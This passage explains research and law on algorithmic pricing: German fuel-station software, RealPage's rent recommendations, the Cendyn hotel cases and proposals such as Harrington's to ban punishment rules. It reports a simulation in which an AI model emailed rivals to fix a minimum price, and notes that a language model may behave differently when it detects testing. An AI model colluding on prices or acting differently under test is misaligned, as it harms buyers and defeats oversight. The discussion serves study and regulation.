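The working paper treats each five-digit postcode as a market. Its estimates for average margins, in euro cents per litre, were as follows.

| | Change in margin | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting station with no competitor | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Adopting station with competitors | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Two-station market, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
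| Two-station market, both adopt | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

The average margin was 8.3 cents, so an extra 3.2 cents is an increase of about 38 per cent. Pump prices in those markets rose by about four cents, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Clark and Ershov report in the final version that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent overall, and by almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted.

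The working paper found no statistically significant effect for stations without competitors, but the range for them includes the 0.9 cents that stations with competitors gained, so the contrast between the two groups is weak evidence. The two-station markets provide much stronger evidence, because if the software worked by forecasting demand, one adopter should have been enough to raise margins. However, both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets, so the range around 3.2 cents is wide.

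The same comparison counts against another explanation that doesn't involve collusion. The economists Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise when one seller's software reacts faster than its rival can, because the slower seller knows it will lose any price war. But in Germany, a station without software earned no more after its rival adopted it.

### A year's delay and a faster response

After both stations had adopted, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is clearly different from zero. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the agents were learning not to compete. If the agents had instead failed to discover that undercutting is profitable, as in apparent collusion, margins should have been high from the start and perhaps fallen later.

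That is a reasonable argument, but the timing is hard to reconcile with Q-learning. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, profits barely moved for about 500,000 rounds, which is roughly a year if each round lasts a minute. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes a year. The real software may have learned far faster than Q-learning does, it may have been trained elsewhere first, or something other than learning may have caused the delay. Human cartels have also taken a long time to raise prices. The data end in December 2018, so the researchers could follow only a few markets for much more than a year.

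The best sign of a mechanism is how stations responded to each other. After both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one would answer the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no such rise in responses to price increases. Undercutting also became rarer. In markets without the software, the usually more expensive station was cheaper than its rival on about three days a month. This almost stopped once both had adopted, although that estimate is only borderline significant.

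The umbrella shops show why a quick response can keep prices up. If shop B matches A's cut from $5.50 to $4.40 at once, A earns $19.04 a day, down from $20.25, so it has no reason to cut. But B also earns $19.04 by matching, compared with $15.30 if it stays at $5.50, so matching benefits B that same day and, by Dorner's standard, needn't be a punishment. Sellers can achieve something similar without learning. In 2015 Shell promised its German loyalty-card holders that each of its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest, and two studies found that average fuel prices rose. Leaving out markets with Shell stations did not change the main results on software.

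This evidence is also partly circular, because a faster reaction to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters. That can't explain why the stations reacted faster only to price cuts, or why the effect was much bigger when both stations had adopted.

### Nobody saw the software

The most serious objection to the study is that the researchers never observed any station using a pricing agent. The trade magazine named a supplier, the Danish company a2i Systems, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. Harrington (2024) nonetheless describes a2i's software as widely adopted there and interprets the results as a case of one outside developer serving many stations. If a2i is right, his interpretation can hold only if the developer was another company.

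Whether two stations share a software supplier matters because the same program might be setting both prices, while stations with different suppliers would have to adapt to each other. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that the data can't distinguish these cases, and they want competition authorities to conduct a census of fuel-pricing software. They also say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any brand or supplier.

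Even the type of software is uncertain. According to a 2016 description, a2i's system takes in sales, traffic and competitors' prices, and uses a neural network to link them to results. The description doesn't mention exploration. In theory, software that only learns how rivals have behaved and then picks the best price for the moment cannot reach a collusive outcome, while software that plans a sequence of prices might. Another supplier reported that 80 to 90 per cent of station owners keep its default settings, so at least some of these programs probably run without much supervision.

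Randomly mislabelling stations would normally make an effect look smaller, not create one. The results are therefore still good evidence that something which changed pricing habits in 2017 also raised margins where both stations had it. Pricing software is the most likely candidate.

Since 1 April 2026, German fuel stations have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) compares margins just before and after the change and finds that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins didn't change significantly. The rise was largest at first and then shrank. The study covers only 28 days during an energy crisis and isn't about algorithms, but the increase is bigger than the one Assad and colleagues attribute to software. Margins in this market evidently move a lot for reasons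 other than software, so measuring the effect of software requires a good comparison group. The rule also affects pricing agents directly, because a station that cuts its price can't raise it again until the next noon.

### How RealPage recommends a rent

In American housing, researchers know who supplies the software. RealPage sells programs that property managers use to collect rent, log repairs and track leases. It also sells pricing software, originally called YieldStar. In December 2017 it bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), and in 2020 it launched a successor to YieldStar, AI Revenue Management. By 2023 about 4.2 million American apartments used one of these products, including over 30 per cent of those in buildings with at least 20 units.

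A landlord can look up the rents that a competitor advertises, but not what its tenants pay or how many of its apartments are about to become vacant. YieldStar uses this kind of nonpublic information. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, citing investigative reporting, says the software collects occupancy rates, lease renewals, discounts and the rents charged by other participating landlords. It uses these data and its own forecasts to recommend a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease.

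The property manager then decides whether to use the recommendation. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes a dashboard with two options, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". RealPage stresses that landlords may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations, but managers reportedly accept them 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In a 2024 lawsuit that ended in a settlement, the US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage pushed customers to switch on automatic acceptance, and that managers who wanted to reject a recommendation had to give a business reason separately for every floor plan in the building. The software is a pricing agent in the full sense only when automatic acceptance is switched on, because otherwise a person still approves each rent.

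RealPage says it uses the pooled data to estimate the price elasticity of demand, which is how much demand falls when rent rises. It could use either of two quite different elasticities. In an earlier version of their paper, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that when a typical building alone raises its rent by 1 per cent, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79 per cent, because many tenants can move next door. They estimated that demand falls by only 1.93 per cent when every building raises its rent by 1 per cent.

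A program that uses the elasticity for the single building gives each landlord ordinary commercial advice. One that uses the elasticity for all its customers together recommends the higher rents that a single owner of all their buildings would charge. It could do this without anyone programming a threat or the software learning to punish anybody. Outsiders can't see which elasticity RealPage uses, so Calder-Wang and Kim tried to infer it from the rents.

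### Quicker pricing or joint pricing

Their data cover large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The 2019 data include 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. The researchers used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which software each management company used and when it started using it. This is a big advantage over the German study, although they assumed that each building had always had the manager it had in 2019.

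Pricing software could help landlords respond faster to changes in demand, or it could help them maximise their joint profit. During a recovery, either would lead to higher rents and more empty apartments than in similar buildings without the software, but the predictions differ for a downturn.

| Effect of the software | In a downturn | In a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Faster response to demand | Lower rents, fewer empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments |
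| Joint pricing | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments |

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and were fuller. From 2014 to 2016, they charged more and were emptier. So the software helps landlords follow the market, and tenants benefited from that for a while. But it can also lead landlords to price jointly at the same time, and this comparison can't show whether joint pricing caused some of the later increase.

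Users with many neighbours on the same software charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Neighbours on the competing software made no significant difference. If the software only made pricing quicker, rents and occupancy among its users should move in the same direction as more nearby buildings adopt it. Joint pricing would produce the pattern found here, but so could rising costs that happened to hit the same neighbourhoods.

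Calder-Wang and Kim therefore built a model of how renters in ten cities choose between apartments and used it to run a conduct test. Suppose buildings X and Y are alike and both use YieldStar, but X is surrounded by other YieldStar buildings and Y isn't. X charges $1,800 and Y charges $1,750. If landlords with the same software maximise their joint profit, X should have a larger markup, which would explain the $50 difference. If each landlord maximises only its own profit, X must cost more to run, for no visible reason. The test compares these hypotheses across many buildings and favours the one whose implied costs are less related to things that should affect only the markup.

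The test results supported joint pricing among users of YieldStar and, separately, among users of LRO before RealPage bought it, but there was no significant evidence of joint pricing across the two products. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised rent on affected apartments by an average of $25 a month in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, though $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments is closer to $1.3 billion.

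They use "coordination" to mean only that rents look more like the result of joint profit maximisation than of separate profit maximisation. They didn't have the code and don't claim to know how the result came about. A test that compares two hypotheses can also favour one that is still inaccurate.

The LRO result is the most puzzling because, according to the Department of Justice, LRO didn't need the same type and quantity of private data from competitors as YieldStar did. If LRO's users still priced jointly, pooling private data may not be essential to joint pricing. Alternatively, the test may be detecting something else that users of the same software have in common. The 2017 takeover could have helped settle this, because it brought two large groups of users under one owner in some cities. Rents in those cities didn't rise significantly more than elsewhere. That might mean there was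 no joint pricing to extend, or just that RealPage kept the two systems apart, as it says it did.

Sharing information can also change prices without collusion, because a landlord who learns that demand is strong may raise the rent in its own interest. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), addresses this issue. The 2026 paper by Calder-Wang and Kim uses a cruder distinction between landlords pursuing their own profit and landlords pursuing joint profit.

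### The White House estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Its estimate is much larger, putting the cost of joint pricing at $70 a month for each apartment priced with RealPage's software, or 4 per cent of the rent. The paper estimates that the total for 2023 was $3.8 billion, and that the monthly cost in six large metropolitan areas was over $100 per apartment.

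A technical appendix, CEA (2024), describes the economists' method. They combined the two elasticities from Calder-Wang and Kim, data on how many apartments in each area used RealPage, and average rents from the property website Zillow. Suppose the average rent in a city is $1,800 and one apartment in five uses the same program.

1. The group's elasticity is assumed to lie a fifth of the way from 4.79 to 1.93, at about 4.22.
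2. A seller that maximises profit has a markup equal to the price divided by the elasticity. For the group, that is $1,800 / 4.22, or about $427, which puts the cost of supplying an apartment at $1,373.
3. A landlord with the same cost who priced alone would face an elasticity of 4.79 and charge about $1,736.
4. The difference, about $64 a month, is the cost of joint pricing.

This calculation would still give $64 if every manager in the city had ignored the software and competed fiercely. The CEA says it assumes that observed rents reflect coordination, and it relies on the earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim for evidence that they do. It also notes that if landlords would have coordinated without the software, the effects of that coordination shouldn't be attributed to the software.

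The CEA calls its $3.8 billion estimate a lower bound, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their neighbours' rents go up. This is correct if the software's users set rents as a single firm would. If some users reject the recommendations, or if the software only partly takes their joint profit into account, the estimate could easily be too high.

The gap between $70 and $25 is also large. Rents rose far too little between 2019 and 2023 to explain it, so most of the gap must come from the methods. The CEA's shortcut treats a city's apartments as one pool, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim's model accounts for which buildings tenants see as alternatives. Their figure is the better guide, though it is also only a rough calculation. Apartment buildings are usually close to full, so a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive building nearby, which reduces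 what landlords can gain by pricing together.

RealPage's published defence predates the CEA's estimate but addresses the assumptions behind it. The company says that its rent data are aggregated and anonymous, that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, and that customers are free to refuse a recommendation. The last point is weakened by the fact that refusing is harder than accepting. The other two don't show which elasticity the software uses, since anonymous data can still be used to work out what would be most profitable for the whole group.

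### Many programs or one

The two markets seem to show different routes to high prices. In the German fuel market, each station's software had access to rivals' public prices, and margins rose only after about a year, which is consistent with separate programs adapting to one another. In housing, competing landlords give their private data to one supplier, whose program recommends rents to all of them and could recommend high ones from the first day. The contrast is imperfect because some German stations may also have shared a supplier without outsiders knowing.

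| | German fuel | American apartments |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers identified users | Sudden changes in pricing habits | Press releases, surveys and social media |
| What the software sees of rivals | Public prices, updated within a minute | Pooled data, some of it private |
| Where the effect appears | Markets where all stations adopted | Among users of the same program |
| What might deter undercutting | The rival's quick response | Pressure to accept the recommendation |
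| Estimated effect | Margins up by almost 40% | Rents up by $25 or $70 a month |

The fourth row matters because sharing a program doesn't remove the temptation to undercut. The alleged obstacles to rejecting a recommendation could deter undercutting, as punishment does in the simulations.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. In one version, those who used it had to let it make every decision until the game ended. The paper found only limited evidence that algorithms encouraged collusion when adoption was voluntary. Some participants kept overriding the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The paper adds that firms might be more willing to adopt algorithms they believed were collusive and profitable, so the result may understate the risk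 of collusion.

The evidence from these two markets is about whether software can weaken competition between sellers. Every driver at a German station sees the same price, and RealPage recommends a rent for an apartment and a lease, not for a particular tenant. The evidence therefore can't show whether agents that recognise customers charge them closer to the most they would pay, or whether the mix of personalised pricing and collusion that Xu and colleagues simulated occurs in practice.

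### Markups at firms that hire for AI pricing

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, cover many more industries than these two, but with much less direct evidence. They searched almost all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to early 2024 for posts that mentioned pricing and required AI skills. Such posts grew more than tenfold but still made up only 1.34 per cent of all pricing jobs in early 2024. They then matched the advertisements to the accounts of listed companies.

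A rise of one percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs was associated with an extra 0.26 per cent of growth in its markup over 13 years, so a ten-point rise would correspond to about 2.6 per cent. This effect is small and fragile. It was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for firms' size, productivity and other characteristics, and it was clear only among medium-sized firms. They also measured markup as sales divided by the cost of goods sold, which can rise for reasons unrelated to pricing, such as a shift in spending from manufacturing to research.

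Job advertisements also miss firms that buy their pricing software from a supplier. A landlord who uses RealPage doesn't need to hire a machine-learning engineer, and neither does a petrol station owner who buys similar software. The study may therefore leave out the kind of adoption that matters most in the fuel and rental markets.

Even if the link between AI pricing and markups is real, it needn't involve collusion. Adams and colleagues explain it with a model of a monopolist, which has no rival to collude with. The firm doesn't know its demand and invests in AI to learn about it. As its estimates improve, it sets prices closer to the most profitable level, and its average markup rises. In the model, the firm learns how demand varies with customers' observable characteristics, so personalised pricing could be part of the explanation. But the job advertisements don't show whether a firm's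 new hires set one price for everybody or a different one for each customer.

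## Agreement: the notion on which competition law turns

Economists suspect that learning software raised petrol stations' margins in small German towns where both stations used it. Even if investigators confirmed this, the owners would probably have broken no competition law unless they had also been in contact with each other.

Sellers break the law by agreeing on prices, whether or not they punish price cuts, so a lawyer and an economist can judge the same conduct differently. If the owners of the umbrella shops agree to charge $5.50 and both charge less from the first day, they have broken the law even though no buyer paid more. If each shop stays at $5.50 because it has seen the other respond to every cut, buyers may overpay for years without either shop breaking the law.

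### Why high prices alone are lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute from 1890, bans any "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read these words together as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes New Jersey, said that plaintiffs must show a "meeting of minds" or something close to it, and then that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

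An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal "per se", so the court doesn't ask whether it did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, and these cases are much harder for plaintiffs to win.

A high price may reflect strong demand or scarce supply. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, treated pricing for maximum profit as a normal way to compete. It is also hard to see what a court could order sellers to do instead. As the legal scholar Donald Turner argued about such sellers in 1962, shop A's manager can't ignore shop B across the road. An order to ignore B would require her to do her job badly, and an order to charge $4 would make the judge a price regulator.

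Secret agreements seldom leave documents, so courts let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. Besides parallel prices, plaintiffs must show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behaviour that would be irrational for a seller acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The Third Circuit says motive and irrational behaviour may prove little when there are only a few sellers, because sellers who merely watch each other also want high prices and avoid cutting them.

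Article 101 of the European Union treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Companies may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, but they may not coordinate through direct or indirect contact.

Very little contact can be enough to establish an agreement. In the *Eturas* case, Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system, whose administrator sent them a message announcing a 3 per cent cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that an agency which knew about the message had joined in, unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

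### Four ways to bring in software

In *Virtual Competition*, Ezrachi and Stucke distinguish four cases, which fit the umbrella shops as follows.

| Ezrachi and Stucke's name | What the shops do | Is there an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | The owners agree on $5.50 and use software to keep prices there | Yes |
| Hub and spoke | Both use the same vendor's program to set prices | It depends on what they knew and accepted |
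| Predictable agent | Each separately installs a fixed rule that instantly matches any price cut | Usually not |
| Digital eye | Each separately installs a learning agent, and the agents come to punish price cuts | Probably not |

Using software to carry out a cartel agreement between people raises no new legal question. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with rivals through pricing algorithms they had agreed to use. The following year the UK's competition authority fined Trod, another online poster seller, for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other. Trod had used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

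Fixed rules that instantly match every price cut can keep prices high without an agreement. Each owner may have chosen such a rule independently, knowing how it would affect the other's incentives. That choice alone doesn't violate Section 1. Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that evidence of the owner's intent might support a case under broader laws on unfair competition.

Most of the litigation has involved shared vendors, because it is often unclear whether a vendor's customers have also agreed with one another.

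### One program in two casino towns

Cendyn sells software that recommends hotel room rates. Guests who had stayed on the Las Vegas Strip sued the company and several hotel owners, claiming at first that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, its contracts with the hotels are the spokes, and the agreement between the hotels is the rim. The trial judge found no facts that suggested the hotels had made such an agreement, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal.

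The remaining argument, an unusual one, was that the hotels' separate licences for the software had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a licence is an agreement, but not that these licences restrained competition in the hotel-room market. Each hotel could reject a recommendation or use other software as well, and sharing an adviser with a rival didn't remove the incentive to undercut it. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late, after which the hotels may all start selling late check-out but still compete with each other.

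The comparison works for a program that tells each hotel what is best for that hotel, but not for one that recommends the prices a single owner of all the hotels would charge. The court didn't have to consider such a program, because the guests hadn't alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. In footnotes, it said that sharing confidential data might change the analysis, and left open whether a hotel that hands over binding control of its prices restrains trade.

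The full court refused to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The Supreme Court declined to hear it four months later. Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports that the guests had asked whether contracts between a pricing vendor and competing firms are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason.

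Guests in Atlantic City sued over the same software with more success. In July 2026 the Third Circuit overturned the dismissal of their case, becoming the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim proceed, as Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes.

These guests did allege a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. According to their complaint, the program continuously collects each hotel's private rates and occupancy, analyses them alongside its rivals' data, and loads a recommended rate into the hotel's booking system. Each hotel allegedly knew that the others were using the program in the same way. The hotels accepted about 90 per cent of the recommendations, and a former Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

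The complaint also relies on how the market changed. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. This pattern is odd for casino hotels, because emptier rooms also mean fewer gamblers. Gambling brought in about 72 per cent of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City in 2017, and rooms only 11 per cent.

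The court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion, which seems too strong. Each hotel could have learned separately, from better software, that it had been underpricing its rooms. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, was also an exception to the trend, as it mostly got fuller. In Las Vegas, guests complained of a similar shift from filling rooms to charging more for them, and the Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel that starts to maximise profit.

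The hotels raised two defences that will come up again in other cases:

- They had started using the software at different times over 14 years, so they could hardly have agreed to adopt it together. The Third Circuit replied that what mattered was their continued use of it from 2018. Software that learns may also become able to coordinate prices only after enough rivals have joined.
- They could override any recommendation. The court answered that sellers who agree on a price have fixed it, even if they don't always stick to it. Cendyn also allegedly reserved overrides for extreme circumstances and scored hotels on how often they used them.

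The court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC. If "a guy named Bob" couldn't lawfully collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. The International Center for Law & Economics had warned that, under this reasoning, petrol stations with identical spreadsheets might count as a conspiracy. The court answered that such stations would be using their spreadsheets separately, without entering one another's private data.

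### Do the two rulings conflict?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Las Vegas and Atlantic City rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues see a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review (*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, 2026). Arnold & Porter considers the rulings largely compatible, because the guests made different claims and alleged different facts. Paul, Weiss likewise stresses that the Las Vegas guests had abandoned the claim on which the Atlantic City guests won (*Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, 2026).

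The rulings look compatible, but one of the differences Arnold & Porter list is weaker than it seems, because the Las Vegas complaint also cited a 90 per cent acceptance rate, which came from Cendyn's marketing, and said that staff needed permission to override a price. The complaint had no live claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and it did not allege that data was pooled.

Holland & Knight (2026) see a consensus emerging among courts about pooled data. If plaintiffs allege that competitors gave a vendor private data, which its algorithm pooled to recommend prices, their case can survive a motion to dismiss. Without that allegation, a claim that the competitors agreed will fail.

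The Open Markets Institute's *Amicus Brief* argues that this focus is too narrow and courts should ask whether competitors have centralised their decisions. That makes economic sense because a vendor might be able to work out a profitable joint price from public data alone. Calder-Wang and Kim's rental study also found signs of joint pricing among users of LRO, which relied less on rivals' private data than YieldStar did.

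Neither appeals court examined how the software works. At this stage, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and the Atlantic City guests still have to prove theirs.

### The RealPage cases

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. They argued that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to supply private data for use in pricing its rivals' apartments, and to use the software in a way that aligned rents. This theory didn't depend on a secret deal between landlords. They alleged that both kinds of agreement harmed competition under the rule of reason. They also accused RealPage of using its data to monopolise the market for rent-setting software.

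The federal agencies had made broader arguments in other cases. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set starting prices, even if their final prices differ. They also argued that an invitation to act together can create an illegal agreement if competitors accept it by their conduct, for example by signing up with the same vendor. The department has continued to file statements in algorithmic pricing cases under the Trump administration, most recently in February 2026 in a case about frozen potatoes.

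The department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' private data.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only when the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not use those data to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing landlords.
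- A court-appointed monitor checks that RealPage complies.

RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement terms restrict the software's data and some of its features, but they don't specify whose profit it should maximise. Year-old data could still show how little demand falls when all landlords raise rents together, although the limit on local estimates makes this harder to exploit.

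The department had also sued several large landlords. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reported in July 2026 that Willow Bridge, a Dallas property manager, was the latest to settle.

Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 landlords, and a federal court in Tennessee handled them together. The court has approved settlements worth $359,925,000, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described by Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented an apartment priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices.

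The settlement money comes to about $86, before legal fees, for each of the 4.2 million apartments that used the software in 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $25 a month to the rent, so the money covers less than four months of the increase. The amount is low partly because of the risk of losing at trial. Because the case settled, the Tennessee court won't decide whether these landlords had an agreement.

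State and local governments are still pursuing their own claims. In September 2026 the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for a total of $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. State attorneys general tried to join settlement talks in the Tennessee litigation. The judge refused but said he would consider their objections, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

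Other trial courts haven't settled on one approach to shared pricing software. Arnold & Porter contrast two rulings. A court in Washington state allowed a per se claim against Yardi, another supplier of rental software, while a court in Illinois dismissed a case against the travel technology company Amadeus in March 2026.

### New statutes in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's competition law. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology, including software, that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The data can be public, so two petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet to track rivals' posted prices might be using a common pricing algorithm.

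The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm only if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the person using or distributing it "coerces" someone else to adopt the recommended price or term. Such conspiracies were already unlawful, but the new wording makes clear that suppliers are covered too.

AB 325 doesn't define "coerces". Presumably a contract that fines a landlord for rejecting a recommendation would count and a polite reminder wouldn't. Most software falls in between. Courts will have to decide whether it is coercion to switch on automatic acceptance by default, to score hotels on their overrides, or to ask for a business reason for each override.

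AB 325 also makes it easier for a case to survive early dismissal. Under the federal *Twombly* decision of 2007, plaintiffs have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and some courts have dismissed complaints because the alleged facts fitted independent behaviour equally well. In California, plaintiffs still have to make an agreement plausible, but they don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This rule applies to every claim under the Cartwright Act, whether or not the claim involves an algorithm.

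New York's law, in force since December 2025, is narrower in subject but stricter. It targets software that collects rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations breaks the law, and plaintiffs don't have to prove that the landlord had an agreement with other landlords. The ban applies even to public data. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech. Connecticut has also passed a ban, and San Francisco was the first of several cities to do so in 2024.

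| | Section 1 and Article 101 | California's AB 325 | New York's rent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software carries out a cartel | Yes | Yes, if it is a common pricing algorithm; older state law covers the rest | Yes, if it combines landlords' data |
| Rivals share a vendor's program | If the rivals agreed, or in Europe also if they knowingly cooperated | If there was a conspiracy or coercion | Yes, for landlords |
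| Separate fixed rules react predictably | Not without agreement or contact | Not without conspiracy or coercion | No |
| Separate agents learn to punish | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The new laws do most about shared vendors. They leave separately run agents almost where they were.

### The argument that there is a gap

The case for a gap in the law runs as follows:

1. Separate learning agents can come to keep prices high by punishing price cuts.
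2. The law on price-fixing applies only if the sellers agreed or made some kind of contact.
3. Sellers who each install an agent and tell it to earn profit, without any contact between them, have done neither.
4. No other law fills the gap.
5. So software can produce the same harm as a cartel, by the same mechanism, without anyone breaking the law.

Simulations support the first premise, but nobody has yet confirmed a case in a real market. Den Boer and colleagues would add that when agents have matching software and settings and start at the same moment, this suggests a deal between their owners. If such a deal is usually necessary, ordinary cartel law will cover most cases. But later experiments, including those that mix different language models, suggest that sellers don't always need matching software.

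The second premise is a fair description of current law. The judge and scholar Richard Posner argued in 1969 that the law should be different, because a seller that keeps its price high expecting others to do the same has in effect accepted an offer. Courts have not adopted that view.

The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because it depends on what the owners know. Suppose shop A's manager reads her agent's log, sees that it drops the price to $3 whenever B undercuts it, and leaves it running because profits are good. She has knowingly adopted a punishment strategy. If B's owner does the same, each is relying on the other. That still looks like lawful mutual awareness, since neither has promised the other anything, but a court might treat it as acceptance of an invitation.

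In Andon Labs' simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol emailed its rivals to propose a minimum price for drinks, and they accepted. The exchange had the form of an ordinary price-fixing agreement. If real shops' agents did this, a court could well attribute the agreement to the shops' owners, as it would if their sales managers had written the emails.

The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, but this power has limits in practice. In 1984 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against four makers of petrol additives that had separately adopted practices that made high prices easier to maintain. The court required evidence that the companies had anticompetitive intent or lacked an independent business reason for what they did. A seller who installed a pricing agent to save labour would have such a reason.

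Those who think existing law is enough often want courts to apply it more imaginatively. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), in its brief in the Atlantic City case, reads Section 1 as protecting independent centres of decision-making and says courts should apply it with AI in mind. This argument is strong against a vendor that sets prices for everyone but much weaker against separate agents, because two shops with their own agents still have two centres of decision-making.

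The test about Bob gives the same result. If each shop hired its own Bob, and both Bobs learned from watching prices that undercutting never pays, they would have done nothing illegal. Defenders of current law can say that software deserves the same treatment as people. The best reply is that people seldom manage to stop undercutting each other without talking, especially when there are more than two or three sellers, so a rule that tolerates it has cost buyers little. If software can do it routinely, the same rule could cost buyers a lot.

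### Judging the pricing rule itself

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington proposed a way to close the gap. He argues that when people collude, the scheme exists only in their heads, which courts can't observe, so the law targets the communication that leads to it. A pricing agent's scheme is in its code or its learned estimates, which investigators can examine. The law could therefore ban certain pricing rules, whether or not anybody communicated.

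An authority could read the code, or feed the agent invented market data and see what price it sets. Suppose the data show that shop B has cut its price from $5.50 to $4.40. If shop A's agent responds by charging $3 for a week and then returns to $5.50, it has a punishment rule. A ban on such rules would also answer Turner's objection, because a court could order shop A to remove the punishment and leave it free to respond to B in other ways.

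Harrington proposes experiments to find out which rules to ban. Researchers would let agents learn in simulated markets, compare the rules of those that ended with high prices and those that ended with competitive ones, and then prohibit the features that led to the high prices. They would also have to check that the prohibition doesn't stop agents from responding to costs and demand, which can benefit buyers.

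Judging an agent by its pricing rule raises serious difficulties. An agent that keeps learning may have a different rule next month. A rule may be harmful only in combination with another agent's rule. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, most of the extra profit disappeared at first. A language model has no compact rule to inspect, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Instant price matching is hard to classify as either punishment or competition, and a ban on punishment would miss apparent collusion altogether.

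Even so, his proposal is the most direct answer to the problem, because it addresses the question economists ask and uses evidence that was never available from human cartels. It would be easiest to defend for agents that give up profit to punish a rival and then return to a high price. Until the research he calls for exists, banning milder responses could easily do more harm than good.

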